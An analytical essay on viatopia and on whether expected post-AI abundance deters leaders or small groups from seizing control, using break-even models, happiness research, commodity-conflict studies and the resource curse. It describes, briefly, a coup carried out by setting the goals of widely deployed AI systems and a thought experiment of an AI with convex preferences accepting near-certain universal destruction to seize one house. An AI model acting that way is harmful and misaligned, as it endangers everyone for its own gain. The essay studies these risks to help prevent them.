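Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, described a different arrangement in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in which many communities pursue their own visions of utopia, people are free to leave, and nobody may impose a vision on anyone else. A monastery and a commune of artists could exist side by side without agreeing on the good life. MacAskill mentions that one could interpret this framework as a viatopia. Nozick, however, considered a world that let people choose among utopias to be the real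 utopia, not just a stage on the way to something else.

Archipelago, which the blogger Scott Alexander proposed in 2014, is similar. People with different values settle different islands and run them as they like. Alexander pays more attention to what would keep exit free in practice. He relies on a central government, which someone would have to run, to stop the islands from attacking each other and to make sure that children hear about life elsewhere and can leave when they grow up. Teaching children about other islands helps because a right to leave is of little use to someone who has never heard of anywhere else to go.

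In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill proposed a related idea, which he calls a morally exploratory world. He hopes that people's free choices would lead the best societies to win out over time. The value of such a world depends heavily on whether that happens. If ten communities have equal resources, only one is building the best feasible kind of society, and the other nine produce nothing of value, then the arrangement is worth a tenth of what it would be if the best community held all the resources, assuming value is proportional to resources. It would be worth half as much only when the best community held half of all resources. People might move there because it was good, but they might also prefer wherever taxes were lowest. The other nine communities need not be worthless, though, and someone who values variety or freedom for its own sake would rate the arrangement much higher.

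Simon, a commenter on the Forethought essay, suggested that markets could play this role if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harm to third parties. Ord replied that even a perfectly working market guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing. That can be true of a world where billions remain poor. Simon agreed that governments would also have to redistribute wealth.

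### Can we describe a viatopia any better than a utopia?

In another comment on the essay, Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. He wrote that if they are no better at it, switching from one to the other is useless or even harmful.

The best reply builds on the comparison with the teenager, whose parents may be wrong about which career would suit her and still be right that she should learn to read. It is often easier to see what would help with many aims than which aim is best. We can also learn from history whether a free press helps a society notice its mistakes, but, as Popper argued, no experiment can decide between two ideals. If we choose the wrong waystation, we can still leave it, provided we have kept our options open.

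This reply works well for some of MacAskill's conditions, such as a low risk of extinction, which almost any plan for the future needs, but less well for the condition that better arguments should win. Somebody has to judge which arguments are better, and Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people disagree strongly about this. The evidence also comes from societies without superintelligence and may be a poor guide to societies with it.

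Education shapes what students want as well as what they can do. A seminary and a military academy may both teach well, but their graduates will probably want different lives. The people who design a viatopia could influence its destination in the same way without meaning to. Mathers's objection is therefore stronger against a detailed plan for viatopia, which would be a kind of blueprint, than against a short list of precautions.

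### Is it any different from solving problems one at a time?

Simon also observed that protopians plausibly pursue the same primary goods, and asked for cases where the two approaches would recommend different actions. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, raised a similar worry that the idea might be trivially obvious. MacAskill agreed that it was not the most substantive idea and called it a framework for organising our thinking, but maintained that it leads to different recommendations.

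MacAskill's main example is again the speed of AI development, where a viatopian may accept slower cures for disease to avoid locking in a terrible future. Wiblin objected that a protopian could also treat the danger from AI as urgent, and MacAskill replied that protopianism would still give no reason to rank it above the diseases. A viatopian, by contrast, can ask which choice does more to improve the chances of a near-best future. That is the right question if MacAskill is right about what is at stake, but two viatopians with different estimates of the danger could still give opposite answers.

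If a company claimed a distant star system tomorrow, nobody would be hungrier or sicker, so a protopian, who works through today's worst problems, would have little reason to object. A viatopian would want to delay the claim or make it temporary, because it could permanently settle who controls the system's resources. A protopian might also never get round to encouraging people to reflect on their values, since a lack of reflection does not look like an emergency.

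The two approaches can also work together. In an online comment, Charbel Raphael proposed that many small societies experiment with their own positive visions, while a "protopia budget" pays for work on the most pressing problems and viatopia provides a shared sense of direction. Charbel Raphael thinks the shared direction would be the hardest part, because shared values usually emerge from history rather than design.

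## Does expected abundance make seizing control a bad bet?

No goal for society will restrain a leader who expects to do better by taking control. Drexler argues that abundance makes the attempt a bad bet, because the leader would risk an enormous gain for a slightly larger one. How bad the bet is depends heavily on what happens to the loser and what the leader wants the resources for.

### The break-even probability

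The break-even probability is the chance of success above which an attempt to seize control is worth more to the actor than cooperating. Suppose A can accept an agreed share of future resources or try to take nearly everything, with a chance p of succeeding. Write U for the utility of an outcome to A. Cooperating is worth U(agreed), and the attempt is worth p × U(victory) + (1 − p) × U(failure). If we set the two equal and solve for p, we get:

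Break-even probability = (U(agreed) − U(failure)) ÷ (U(victory) − U(failure))

For example, if A values failure at 0, the agreed share at 6 and victory at 10, A should cooperate unless its chance of victory is greater than 0.6.

The figures below are this report's own illustration, based on Drexler's two-party model. He did not calculate this threshold. The parties start with equal shares of a total of 1. An agreement would split the enlarged total equally, while victory would give A 90% of it. The table compares logarithmic utility with linear utility, under which twice the resources are always worth twice as much.

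We also have to decide what failure means. The conflict might destroy the growth and put A back where it is today, with 0.5. Or the growth might survive, leaving A with a 10% share of it.

| Growth of the total | What failure leaves A | Threshold, logarithmic | Threshold, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Today's holdings | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10 times | Today's holdings | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 times | Today's holdings | 0.92 | 0.56 |
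| Any size | 10% of the enlarged total | 0.73 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the agreed share is 500, victory brings 900 and failure leaves 0.5. On a natural-log scale, the agreed share is 6.91 above failure and victory is 7.50 above it, a ratio of 0.92. With linear preferences, the ratio is 499.5 ÷ 899.5, or 0.56.

Drexler's argument holds up well when a failed attempt to seize control means losing the growth. A leader with logarithmic utility would need to be more than 92% sure of winning, and Drexler has argued elsewhere that no state can justifiably be confident of winning an AI race. But leaders act on their own estimate of their chances, and some are overconfident. With linear preferences, the threshold also rises as the total grows, but it never passes five-ninths, because A values the step from 500 to 900 as much as any other 400 units.

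When the growth survives the conflict, its size makes no difference. It multiplies all three outcomes by the same factor, and the factor cancels out. After thousandfold growth, even a defeated A is far richer than today, so abundance has made losing comfortable as well. (After only 50% growth, defeat would leave A poorer than today, which is why 0.73 is higher than the 0.41 in the first row.)

A conflict can also destroy part of what the winner would gain. If it destroys more than about 44% of the enlarged total, 90% of what remains is less than the half that A could have had by agreement. A would then do better to agree even if it were certain to win, whether its preferences were linear or logarithmic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that where cooperation is what gets the world safely to abundance, a smaller fraction of the result can be more than an actor should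 expect from winning the competition.

Expected abundance therefore deters people from seizing control mainly when the fight would endanger the abundance itself, as a war between nuclear powers would. A quiet coup might not. 80,000 Hours describes how a few people could seize control by choosing the goals of AI systems that are then used throughout the economy, the government and the military. Factories and laboratories could keep running, and most of the growth might survive whether the plotters won or lost.

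### A small group with far more to gain

A party that already owns half of everything can at most double its share by seizing control, while a small conspiracy could multiply its share many times over. For example, a group might hold a billionth of the world's resources, about as much as eight people of average wealth. Peaceful growth would make its holdings a thousand times larger. Successfully seizing control would bring the same growth and also multiply the group's share by a billion, so that it owned everything.

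With logarithmic utility, every tenfold gain in resources is worth the same amount. Peace brings the group three such gains and victory brings twelve, so if failure returns it to its present holdings, the threshold probability of success is 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25. The group would therefore gamble on a one-in-three chance, although the same thousandfold growth from peace raised the threshold to 0.92 for the two equal parties. With linear utility, it would accept a chance of about one in a billion.

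The threshold also depends on the penalty for failure. If failed plotters kept only a thousandth of their present holdings, it would rise to 0.4. If they ended up ten times richer than today, because even disgraced citizens of a very rich society live well, it would fall to about 0.18.

A group that already controls a thousandth of the world's resources can multiply its share only a thousandfold, so its threshold is 0.5. The people with the least therefore have the most to gain, but they normally have hardly any chance of success. The worrying case is a group that has modest holdings but controls something decisive, such as the most capable AI system.

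The obvious reply is that nobody can enjoy owning the world a billion times more than owning a billionth of it. Logarithmic utility doesn't imply that anyone could, but under it a rise from $50 million to $50 billion a year is still worth as much as a rise from $50,000 to $50 million. Many people would find it hard to believe that they value the two equally.

Economists use an elasticity to measure the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1%. For logarithmic utility, this elasticity is exactly 1. *The Marginal Utility of Income* estimates it from four cross-sectional surveys of happiness and two surveys that followed people over time, covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. The estimates range from 1.19 to 1.34, so the value of an extra dollar falls somewhat faster than logarithmic utility implies.

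For an elasticity e other than 1, the usual formula for the utility of resources c is (c^(1−e) − 1) ÷ (1 − e). The next table applies it to both cases, assuming thousandfold growth and that failure returns the actor to today's holdings. It includes e = 0.8 for comparison.

| Elasticity | Threshold for one of two equal parties | Threshold for the small group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 0.92 | 0.25 |
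| 1.19 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1.34 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The threshold for two equal parties hardly changes, while the small group's threshold ranges from almost zero to 0.90. When the elasticity is above 1, utility has a ceiling. At 1.34, thousandfold growth takes the group about 90% of the way from its present position to that ceiling, so owning the whole world could add only the remaining 10%. At 0.8 there is no ceiling, and extra wealth keeps adding utility. Whether abundance would deter a small group therefore depends on a fairly small difference in the estimated elasticity, extrapolated to levels of wealth that nobody has ever had.

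### How fast does money lose its value?

The best-known recent findings on money and happiness fit a logarithmic curve rather well. The researcher Matthew Killingsworth told Nautilus, for *Does More Money Make Us Happier*, that for 80 to 85% of people a 10% rise in income goes with the same rise in happiness at every income level. For the rest, who are among the least happy, the gains stop at some point.

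Killingsworth then looked for a point where money stops mattering to the very rich, and found no sign of one. His *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares 33,269 people in the United States with two wealthy samples, of 49 and 2,129 people. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, people on low incomes rated their satisfaction with life just above 4 on a seven-point scale, and the wealthiest groups came close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times the gap between middle and low incomes.

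These are correlations, and Killingsworth warns that money alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference. Lotteries provide a cleaner test because chance decides who gets the money. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* covers 3,362 players, grouped so that only luck determined prize size within each group. An after-tax prize of $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, which is a small effect. The study doesn't show how much less a second $100,000 would add.

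None of this evidence covers wealth on the scale Drexler's argument considers. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, who studied the happiness of millionaires, note that standard surveys include very few rich people. In the main German survey, only 0.67% of the sample had a household income above $120,000. Killingsworth's wealthy samples include much richer people, but a thousandfold rise from an ordinary American income would give a family tens of millions of dollars a year, and the small group's prize for winning is a billion times larger still. A seven-point scale would also have little room left to show the difference.

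Hammitt (2026) raises the more basic objection that there is no objective way to compare differences in wellbeing between people. Every method of estimating the marginal utility of income therefore relies on strong assumptions, which the people who use the estimates don't always recognise. The elasticities of 1.19 to 1.34 are reasonable guides to taxing middle incomes, but they are weak evidence for predicting what someone would risk to take control of the world.

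### Who has had enough?

Another approach is to ask people how much they want. Bain and Bongiorno (2022) surveyed 7,860 people in 33 countries on six continents for *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*. Participants imagined their absolutely ideal life and then chose one of eight hypothetical lotteries, with prizes from $10,000 to $100 billion (Reynolds 2022, *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth*). In 86% of the countries, most people thought $10 million or less would be enough.

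This supports Drexler's argument. Someone who owns $100,000 and has no use for more than $10 million would have $100 million after thousandfold growth, ten times as much as she could use. Seizing control would add nothing, so her break-even probability of success would be 1, and no uncertain attempt would be worthwhile.

But a substantial minority chose the $100 billion prize. In the first of the survey's two rounds, 32% of American participants and 8% of Chinese participants did so. In the second, the share ranged from 11% in Russia to 39% in Indonesia. People who chose the prize were more likely than the others to say they would use the money to address social problems, though most still planned to spend it on themselves. They also placed more value on power and success.

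That last finding matters because a power grab does not need a majority. The people in a position to attempt one are founders, generals and heads of state. Becoming any of these takes ambition, so they are probably more like the minority than the average respondent is. But the survey did not test this, and choosing a hypothetical lottery ticket is very different from risking prison or death.

Bain has also challenged the older evidence that wants grow as fast as income. The economist Richard Easterlin had used a survey of Americans from 1975 to 1991 to argue that people always want about two more items than they have from a list of ten desirable goods, such as a second car or a holiday home. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno used the same data again, this time with all 11,865 respondents. Bain reports in *Is modern economics built on a lie?* that people with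 higher incomes had fewer unmet wants, and that many had none. Only about half said they wanted a lot of money.

The list of ten consumer goods is short, as Bain admits, and people who own all ten may want others. Still, the two surveys make it plausible that wealth satisfies many people's personal wants. It is less clear whether wealth lets them do everything they would like to do with money.

### Aims that absorb any amount of money

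Many people would like to end a disease, spread a religion or protect a rainforest, and such aims can absorb money long after a person has every comfort she wants. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these aims come to dominate the spending of anyone who gets rich enough. Their model is U = f(x) + y, where x is what a person spends on herself and y is what she spends on altruistic ends. As she spends more on each, f(x) levels off while y keeps adding value at the same rate.

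For example, a woman might get ln x units of utility from spending x dollars on herself, and one unit from every million dollars she gives to her cause. Another dollar for herself is then worth 1/x units, while another dollar for the cause is always worth one millionth of a unit, so she spends her first million on herself and everything beyond it on the cause. With the same values throughout, she gives the cause nothing if she has $500,000, half her money if she has $2 million, and 99.9% if she has $1 billion.

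This is a problem for Drexler's argument because the woman's preferences are linear beyond her first million. If she owns $1 million today, her threshold in the two-party contest is about 0.56 after thousandfold growth, compared with 0.92 for someone who spends only on herself. If she led the small group, she would accept odds of about one in a billion. Growth has satisfied the wants that made cooperation attractive to her, so seizing control looks better given those that remain.

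The ends need not be altruistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a person could value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, collect galaxies for their own sake, or want ever more shrines to himself. They expect that if people deliberately decide how to use cosmic resources, most will go toward satisfying whichever preferences level off most slowly.

To see whether today's rich already behave like this, they roughly estimated how much billionaires give away. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, that wealth could yield $800 billion a year without reducing the principal. Billionaires give about $50 billion, or 6% of that potential income. The $50 billion is inferred from giving by everyone with more than $30 million in assets. That group gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold about a quarter of its wealth, which suggests $40–50 billion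 if they give at the same rate.

Other evidence suggests that wealth has not made people much more generous. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says that in two earlier waves of wealth concentration, the rich gave at a fairly steady 1% or 1.5% a year, despite very public efforts to persuade them to give more.

Billionaires reinvest most of their income, so philanthropy is a larger share of their spending than the 6% figure suggests. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it may be 20–50%. The estimate is weak evidence that wealth makes people altruistic, but it isn't evidence that billionaires have as much wealth as they want. Someone who reinvests a fortune may be saving for a cause, may enjoy controlling a company, or may never have thought about what the money is for. Either of the first two motives could make a larger share worth fighting for.

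A person with a linear moral aim might well conclude that she ought to seek power. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone with a billionth of all power, in a world where nobody else will come to share her values. They suppose that the future is on track to be worth one hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if she controlled everything. If a lifetime of ambition multiplied her power a hundredfold, the future's value would rise to one millionth of that maximum. But if many people's values would converge, she could plausibly do more good by slightly improving humanity's chance of survival. Raising that chance by one part in 100,000, when the surviving future is worth 10% of the best one, achieves about as much as the lifetime of ambition.

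Expected abundance gives most idealists a good reason not to seek power. But *Convergence and Compromise* concedes in a footnote that this argument works only for people who are not already extremely powerful. A head of state or the head of a leading AI company, who has the best chance of seizing control, might begin with a thousandth of all power instead of a billionth, and a hundredfold increase would then be worth a great deal by her standards.

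An agent with convex preferences, for whom each further unit of resources is worth more than the one before, is more dangerous than an agent with linear ones. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes such an agent, an AI that owns almost the whole world except for one house, whose owner has a bomb that could destroy the universe. The house would add a minute fraction to the AI's resources, yet the AI would accept almost certain destruction for a chance of taking it.

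Nobody is quite like that, but a believer in a blueprint can come close. Suppose he thinks the ideal society is worth 1 and half of it, which is all compromise could give him, is worth nothing. If failure is also worth nothing, his break-even probability is zero. He would try to take control however small his chance of success, even if growth let him build far more with his half.

### Rank and power

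Abundance also does little for people who want to have more than others. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a key assumption of the argument from abundance is that actors care more about absolute gains than about their relative position. Some researchers have argued that happiness itself depends on relative position. On this view, as Reason (2012) described it, people become happier by getting ahead of their neighbours but not by getting richer along with them. The economist Richard Layard concluded that above $15,000 a head, a higher average income did not guarantee greater happiness. If that is right, a thousandfold expansion shared by everybody might leave people about as happy as they are now.

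Killingsworth's results do not settle the matter, because richer people within a country usually also rank higher. Comparing rich and poor Americans therefore can't separate the pleasure of having money from the pleasure of having more than others.

We can include rank in the break-even formula by supposing that A cares only about its share of the total. If failure leaves A with 10%, the threshold is 0.5, regardless of growth. If the conflict destroys the growth and returns both parties to their present halves, the threshold is zero, because A's share is the same as under the agreement. The danger of losing the abundance, which was the strongest deterrent for someone who wanted resources, therefore doesn't deter someone who wants only to be ahead.

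Experiments suggest that most people are not so competitive. *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates from 40 articles of how much people mind unequal payments. All the articles use Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, in which a person's utility is her own payment minus a penalty for any gap between it and another person's. On average, each unit by which a person is behind lowers her utility by 0.467 units. Each unit by which she is ahead lowers it by 0.331, so the average person also dislikes being ahead.

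In the linear case, A's share is again 50% by agreement, 90% after victory and 10% after failure. The penalties for the gap of 80 percentage points reduce the value of victory from 0.9 to about 0.64, and the value of failure from 0.1 to about −0.27. This raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.85 at any level of growth. An ordinary dislike of inequality could therefore deter a power grab even where abundance makes no difference.

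Relying on this would be rash, though. Even with an average of 0.331, some people may enjoy being ahead of others, and they are the ones to worry about. People who share small sums fairly with a stranger in an experiment may also behave differently when they could gain control of a country and the other person is a rival they fear.

The desire for power over others is even harder to measure, and we can learn little about it from experiments on dividing money. Suppose that A has logarithmic utility and also values ruling as much as a further thousandfold increase in its wealth. Victory then brings an extra 6.91 units of utility that no agreement can provide. If A would get none of the growth after failing, the chance of success it needs falls from 0.92 to 0.48. More growth would raise that threshold again, but if A valued ruling twice as much, it would need only about a one-in-three chance.

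An agreement could offer such a person a high office, but not unlimited power, because other people would have to give up theirs. The remaining ways to deter them are to make seizing control less likely to succeed or to make the consequences of failure worse.

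## What does the record show about sudden wealth and conflict?

No society has become a thousand times richer within a few years, but many have had smaller windfalls, usually because they found oil or the price of an export jumped. Some of them became calmer, as we might expect if Drexler is right that abundance makes cooperation a better strategy than conquest, but others became more violent.

Economists explain the difference by two opposing effects. Higher wages discourage fighting, because a farm worker who joins an armed group gives up better pay. Fighting becomes more tempting when there is more wealth to capture. Most booms have both effects, and the outcome depends on which is stronger.

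### Coffee and oil in Colombia

*Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Dube and Vargas, 2013) tested both effects in Colombia's civil war. The war began in the 1960s as a communist insurgency, and by the late 1990s left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the army were all fighting in it. The study counted attacks, clashes and deaths in 978 municipalities from 1988 to 2005, using a record of more than 21,000 incidents drawn from newspapers and a network of Catholic priests.

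Coffee and oil were among Colombia's largest exports, and their prices moved for reasons that had little to do with local violence. Coffee became much cheaper after 1997 because Brazil and Vietnam were exporting far more of it. Colombia sells enough coffee to affect the world price, so Dube and Vargas used only the price changes they could trace to exports from Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia. They checked whether violence changed more in places that produced a lot of coffee or oil than in places that didn't.

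The table shows the extra violence in the average producing municipality, compared with municipalities that did not produce the good.

| Type of violence | Coffee price falls by about half, 1997–2003 | Oil price nearly quadruples, 1998–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Guerrilla attacks | +18% | No clear change |
| Paramilitary attacks | +31% | +14% |
| Clashes between armed groups | +22% | No clear change |
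| Deaths | +14% | No clear change |

(The study gives the price changes as 68% and 137%, but these are differences in logarithms.) In coffee-growing areas, the slump led to about 1,000 additional deaths over seven years.

Wages and public revenue changed in line with the two effects. For every 1% fall in the coffee price, wages in the average coffee municipality fell by 0.56% and working hours by 0.43%, compared with places that grew no coffee. The oil price had no clear effect on either. When it rose, though, local governments in oil areas took in more revenue, and paramilitaries there kidnapped more politicians and community leaders. In one municipality, paramilitaries forced officials to give public contracts to particular firms and then took 30% of the money. People called the country's main oil pipeline "the flute" because other paramilitaries drilled into it so often.

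Dube and Vargas also considered whether coffee farmers had switched to coca, the raw material for cocaine, and so brought in the violence of the drug trade. Satellite images showed no such switch. Coal and gold prices had effects like those of oil prices. Sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco followed the same pattern as coffee, but the evidence on those four crops is only a correlation.

The oil result is less secure than the coffee result because it rests on 39 oil-producing municipalities and appears in only one of the four measures. Comparisons between countries also support the wage effect better than the prize effect. Economists disagree about whether changes in export prices cause civil wars. Where they find an effect, it is strongest for falling farm prices, and oil and mineral prices make no clear difference.

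Unfortunately, the wage effect is less likely to carry over to AI. Higher coffee prices reduced violence by raising wages for the same rural workers that armed groups were recruiting. Someone who used AI systems to seize power would need few recruits, so higher wages would do little to stop him. The oil money is a closer parallel because it came from a few sites, and a gang could get at it by threatening a few officials.

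### Two booms of the same size

Dube and Vargas adapted their reasoning from a model that Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008) set out in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*. The economy in the model has two industries. One relies more on labour, and the other relies more on capital, such as machinery. Some people work in neither and live by taking a share of what the others produce. As their number grows, they take more in total but less per head. People move between working and fighting until both pay equally well, which happens when:

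Share taken by fighters = (wage × number of fighters) ÷ (income from capital + wage × total number of workers and fighters)

To illustrate with hypothetical figures, suppose there are 100 people, and the share that fighters take is 2% times the square root of the number of fighters.

| | Wage | Income from capital | Fighters | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 1.0 | 100 | 16 | 184 |
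| Boom in the labour-intensive industry | 1.5 | 75 | 9 | 212 |
| Boom in the capital-intensive industry | 0.8 | 160 | 36 | 211 |

Both booms raise output by about 15%. The first makes labour scarcer, so wages rise and almost half the fighters go back to work. In the second, the growing industry needs few workers and the shrinking one lays off many. Wages fall and there is more to steal, so the number of fighters more than doubles. Dal Bó and Dal Bó show that the extra fighting can leave everyone worse off than before the boom, the opposite of what Drexler hopes for.

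In this model, a wage subsidy reduces fighting because people lose it when they leave their jobs, but giving everyone the same sum of money does not, because people receive it whether they work or fight. The model is too pessimistic about cash payments because it ignores diminishing marginal utility, which makes a person with a comfortable income less willing to risk it. Still, a universal income paid from AI profits would probably discourage fighting less than an equal rise in wages, unless people who took up arms stopped receiving the income.

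These results hold only if fighting requires more labour, relative to capital, than the rest of the economy does. This condition could fail if drones and software did the fighting. A boom in capital income might then discourage conflict, because computers used in a coup cannot be used to earn money elsewhere. The deterrent would be strong if a coup tied up much of a country's computing capacity for years, but a successful coup might take only days.

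### Oil and autocracy

Oil can also help a ruler keep power without war. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives mainly on income from a resource rather than on taxing its people's work. A common argument is that the rulers of such a state can ignore their citizens because they do not need them to be productive.

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about AI and political power, Drago and Laine (2025) cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti of what happened after countries discovered oil. Most became less democratic, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Studying discoveries gives better evidence than simply comparing oil states with other states, because nobody can predict exactly when a search will succeed. The evidence is still imperfect, because governments decide how hard to look.

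Scholars disagree about whether oil itself causes autocracy, since oil states may have other things in common, such as a history of weak institutions. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that they did not become more autocratic as they relied more on resources. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect emerged only after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to keep much more of the profit. If so, the danger depends on how much of the money the ruler can collect, and a country may have plenty of oil for decades before the danger appears.

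Rulers with similar oil wealth can also treat their people very differently. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of a little over $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had the same autocrat for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's small circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt, though Sultan Qaboos of Oman did so without giving up power.

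Norway is the best-known exception to the pattern. When it found oil in the late 1960s, it was already prosperous and had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. It had a capable civil service with little corruption, and the press watched the government closely. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. This is good evidence that strong institutions can survive sudden wealth, but not that wealth creates them.

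Like Norway, the United States, where many leading AI companies are based, is an old democracy, which is some reason for hope. But AI might allow a leader to govern without soldiers and civil servants, which oil never did for Norway's prime ministers.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that AI could put every government in the position of a rentier state. Governments and companies now have a reason to invest in people, because healthy and educated workers produce more and pay more tax. That reason would disappear if AI did the work. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies and the businesses that use AI, and would get no return from spending on schools. People without jobs could not strike or threaten to leave, so they would lose most of their bargaining power. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse.

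Drago and Laine expect the "intelligence curse" created by AI to be stronger than the resource curse. AI doesn't run out as oil does, so it wouldn't give rulers the same reason to develop the rest of the economy. An oil state also needs people to guard the palace and run the ministries, work that AI could do. Drago and Laine compare this with the effect of metals on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield and held most of the power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power became more widely shared.

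They also suggest that a steep rise in the share of government revenue from AI companies would be a warning sign that the curse is taking hold. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

One reply is that citizens who pay no tax can still vote. Drago and Laine agree that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse, but they doubt it would be secure without economic incentives to support it. They believe liberal democracy spread partly because industrial states needed educated and enterprising people. If so, a government that no longer needed them might find it easier to weaken elections. This is a reason to worry about democracies over several decades, but it is less useful for judging whether one would fail in the first few years.

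Another reply is that after thousandfold growth, supporting everyone comfortably would take only a tiny share of income, so even a mildly generous ruler might pay for it. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften the effects of inequality, but point out that neither greed nor competition between states has a natural stopping point. A state that fears its rivals may begrudge even a small expense. People who live on a ruler's generosity can also lose everything if he changes his mind.

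AI may also be less like oil than the comparison suggests. An oilfield lies under one country, whereas software can run anywhere with enough computers. If many companies sold similar AI systems, competition would lower prices, most of the benefit would go to users, and there would be no large profits for a government to live on. Drago and Laine want to encourage this outcome by spreading AI widely and building tools that make human workers more productive. They do not regard the curse as inevitable, and their argument is strongest if a few companies control the best systems and people have nothing left to sell.

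### Growing up with growth

The evidence for a calming effect is partly psychological. In *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed roughly 20,400 US residents on whether gains for one group tend to mean losses for another, for example in trade between countries. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, which averaged about 0.51.

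People whose households ranked higher in income than their parents' households scored lower. Respondents placed both households on a five-step scale of income relative to other families, and each step up from their parents went with a score 0.022 lower, about a tenth of a standard deviation. This difference is small, and it does not bear directly on Drexler's argument, because a whole society cannot rise in rank together.

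Chinoy and colleagues used World Values Survey data from 72 countries to compare people who had grown up during faster and slower economic growth. Those who experienced more growth in their first 20 years thought in less zero-sum terms, even after the researchers accounted for country and year of birth. According to a summary by the American Economic Association (2026), younger Americans think in more zero-sum terms than older ones, which the researchers attribute to the growth each generation experienced in childhood.

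This supports Drexler's hope that abundance can change how people see their rivals, but the change may come too late. A president who is 60 when AI transforms the economy will have spent their first 20 years in the twentieth century. The effects of past injustice may last even longer. Americans who reported that an ancestor had been enslaved scored about 0.08 higher than others, nearly four times the difference associated with one step of mobility. People who lose their livelihoods or political rights during the transition to AI might pass on a similar view of the world, even if their grandchildren become rich.

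A less zero-sum outlook does not necessarily make people more peaceful either. Chinoy and colleagues found that people with this outlook tend to be less supportive of both redistribution and limits on immigration, but the researchers did not measure violence.

### Development, trade and peace

Poor countries have more civil wars than rich ones, which is among the most robust findings in the field. This is partly because war makes countries poor. Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite an estimate that a typical African civil war costs about 60% of a year's national income. But poverty also seems to cause war. Edward Miguel and colleagues studied how growth affects conflict in sub-Saharan Africa by using changes in rainfall, which affect harvests but aren't caused by war. They found that years of poor growth made conflict more likely. The explanation is probably the same as in Colombia's coffee regions, since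 most people in sub-Saharan Africa lived by farming.

Trade can also give groups a reason to keep the peace. Chinoy and colleagues describe research by Saumitra Jha on South Asian cities where Hindu and Muslim merchants once depended on each other for long-distance trade. The merchants gained from each other's work, and neither group could have kept the trade going by driving the other out. These cities still tend to have more trust and less religious conflict than others. But trade does not always prevent war between states, as Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

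AI could weaken this motive for peace even as it makes countries richer. A state whose machines can produce almost everything at home needs foreign partners less. It would have more reason to keep the peace if it still depended on other countries for chips or raw materials that it could not take by force.

### Who receives the wealth, and who can take it

Growth has reduced violence most clearly where it raised the incomes of people who might otherwise have fought, and where they would have lost those incomes by fighting. It also helps if the wealth is hard to seize. Income from Colombian coffee is much harder to divert than oil revenue, because the coffee comes mostly from small farms and has to be picked by hand. An armed group that wanted all of the income would have to control a large area and keep the people there working.

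Without deliberate changes, AI wealth would probably be more like oil wealth. It would come from a few companies and data centres, and most people would get their share through the government, if they got one at all. The leaders who might attempt a power grab would already be rich, so more income would not deter them the way a better wage can deter a farm worker from fighting.

Making the wealth harder to capture would lower the value of victory and so raise the break-even probability. For example, several countries could each control something the data centres need, so that output would collapse if one of them tried to take over. Governments could also spread the income more widely by giving every citizen shares in AI companies. But shares are worth something only while courts and officials enforce the owners' claims, and a ruler who no longer needed the cooperation of those courts and officials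 could cancel the shares.

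## Why might rivals fight even when all would gain from cooperating?

Rivals sometimes fight over a prize even though both know that fighting will shrink it. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated this as a puzzle. War takes lives and money, so both sides would have been better off agreeing to its eventual outcome without fighting. We therefore have to explain why they failed to reach a bargain that each of them preferred, not just why a leader expected to gain from fighting.

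### The bargain that should exist

Suppose A and B must divide $100. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20, or $30, to each side. Any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting, so many peaceful bargains are possible.

Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and the losses from fighting, as fractions of the prize, would be a for A and b for B. A prefers any share above p − a to war, and B prefers any division that leaves A with less than p + b. Since both losses are positive, there are always divisions that both sides prefer to war. A can demand more if it is stronger, but such divisions still exist.

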